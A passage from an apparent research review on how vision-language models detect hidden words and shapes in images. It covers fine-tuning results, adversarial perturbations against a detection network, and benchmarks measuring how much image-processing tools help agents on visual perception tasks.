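Fine-tuning models to recognize other hidden content has shown a similar weakness. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B on 2,500 IlluChar images. The model improved on IlluChar, though less than with SMSP, and barely improved on other hidden patterns.

JPEG compression, random noise and a temporary reduction in size changed ControlTrace's scores on the weakest pictures by at most 2.3 points. But someone who has a copy of the network can calculate faint changes that spoil its drawings. Such changes, limited to 3% of the brightness range, cut accuracy on the weakest outlines from 43.3% to 9.0%, and compressing the picture afterwards didn't restore it. The same changes barely affected SMSP on strongly conditioned strings, where it still scored 92.3%. An evader would need people to still see the hidden shapes, but Liu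 and colleagues didn't check whether they could.

### Models that process the image themselves

In all these experiments, a researcher decided to blur or redraw the picture before the model received it. Many AI systems can now do this themselves by writing code or calling an image tool. A model that tried a few blurs when an image showed signs of hidden content would hardly need SMSP.

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of this on hidden words. GestaltBench, the newest benchmark, doesn't settle it, because Pu and colleagues allowed no tools and only one response per picture.

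Gao and colleagues are sceptical of tools in general. They argue that a model with tools still reasons in text, and compare giving it tools to giving a blind poet a better pen. The results of SMSP on words hidden in scenes count against this view. A blurred copy goes back through the visual encoder as a new picture, and the encoder can often capture letters that it missed in the original. The model then only has to select the right view, rather than reason about the hidden letters in text.

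It is less certain whether a model would choose to blur an image. In *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, Wang and Wang (2026) gave Gemini Flash models a set of tools for questions about visual illusions and anomalies. The tools included cropping, colour-channel separation and a strong blur for revealing hidden patterns, and the instructions recommended tools for each type of question. The models rarely used the blur. That may be reasonable, since only some of the questions involve hidden content. Wang and Wang don't report a separate score for those questions.

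Wang and Wang also found that models can answer incorrectly even after drawing the right picture. When asked whether a line was straight, the models usually drew a straight reference line in the right place, but then often answered that the two lines matched even where the picture plainly showed a curve. Wang and Wang suspect that the models relied more on what they had learned to expect from famous illusions than on their own drawings. An unfamiliar hidden word wouldn't trigger such a memory, but a model might be just as likely to stick to its first description of a street.

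*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) has the best figures on how much tools can help. Its 85 questions involve counting regions, following tangled ropes and comparing shapes in realistic pictures. GPT-5.5 answered 10.6% correctly without tools and 37.6% as a coding agent that could write and run its own image-processing programs. With the same change, Claude Fable 5 rose from 3.5% to 50.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 from 2.4% to 24.7%. Three people averaged 96.1%.

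Tools therefore closed up to half of the gap on these tasks. The remaining errors commonly occurred because the agents' programs mistook shadows and textures for parts of the target, and because the agents didn't notice these mistakes even when they were visible in the picture they had just produced. The agents took 12 to 15 minutes per question, while people needed about half a minute, and each question cost between $2.74 and $7.63 in computing.

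Hidden words should be easier than counting ropes, because one standard blur often reveals the letters, which VLMs read well. Counting ropes requires a program that works on a particular texture, and Zhang and colleagues found that tools helped most where a simple, reliable calculation existed. Faint outlines are harder to recover, and no single filter in Liu and colleagues' tests got above 15% at strength 1.0.

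The agent would also have to suspect that the picture hid something. A fair test would give the same model FreqBlind's pictures with and without tools, include scenes that hide nothing, and mention hidden content in only some of the questions. It should record how often the agent blurs or shrinks the picture as well as how often it answers correctly, because never trying a blur and misreading a blurred picture are different failures that need different remedies.
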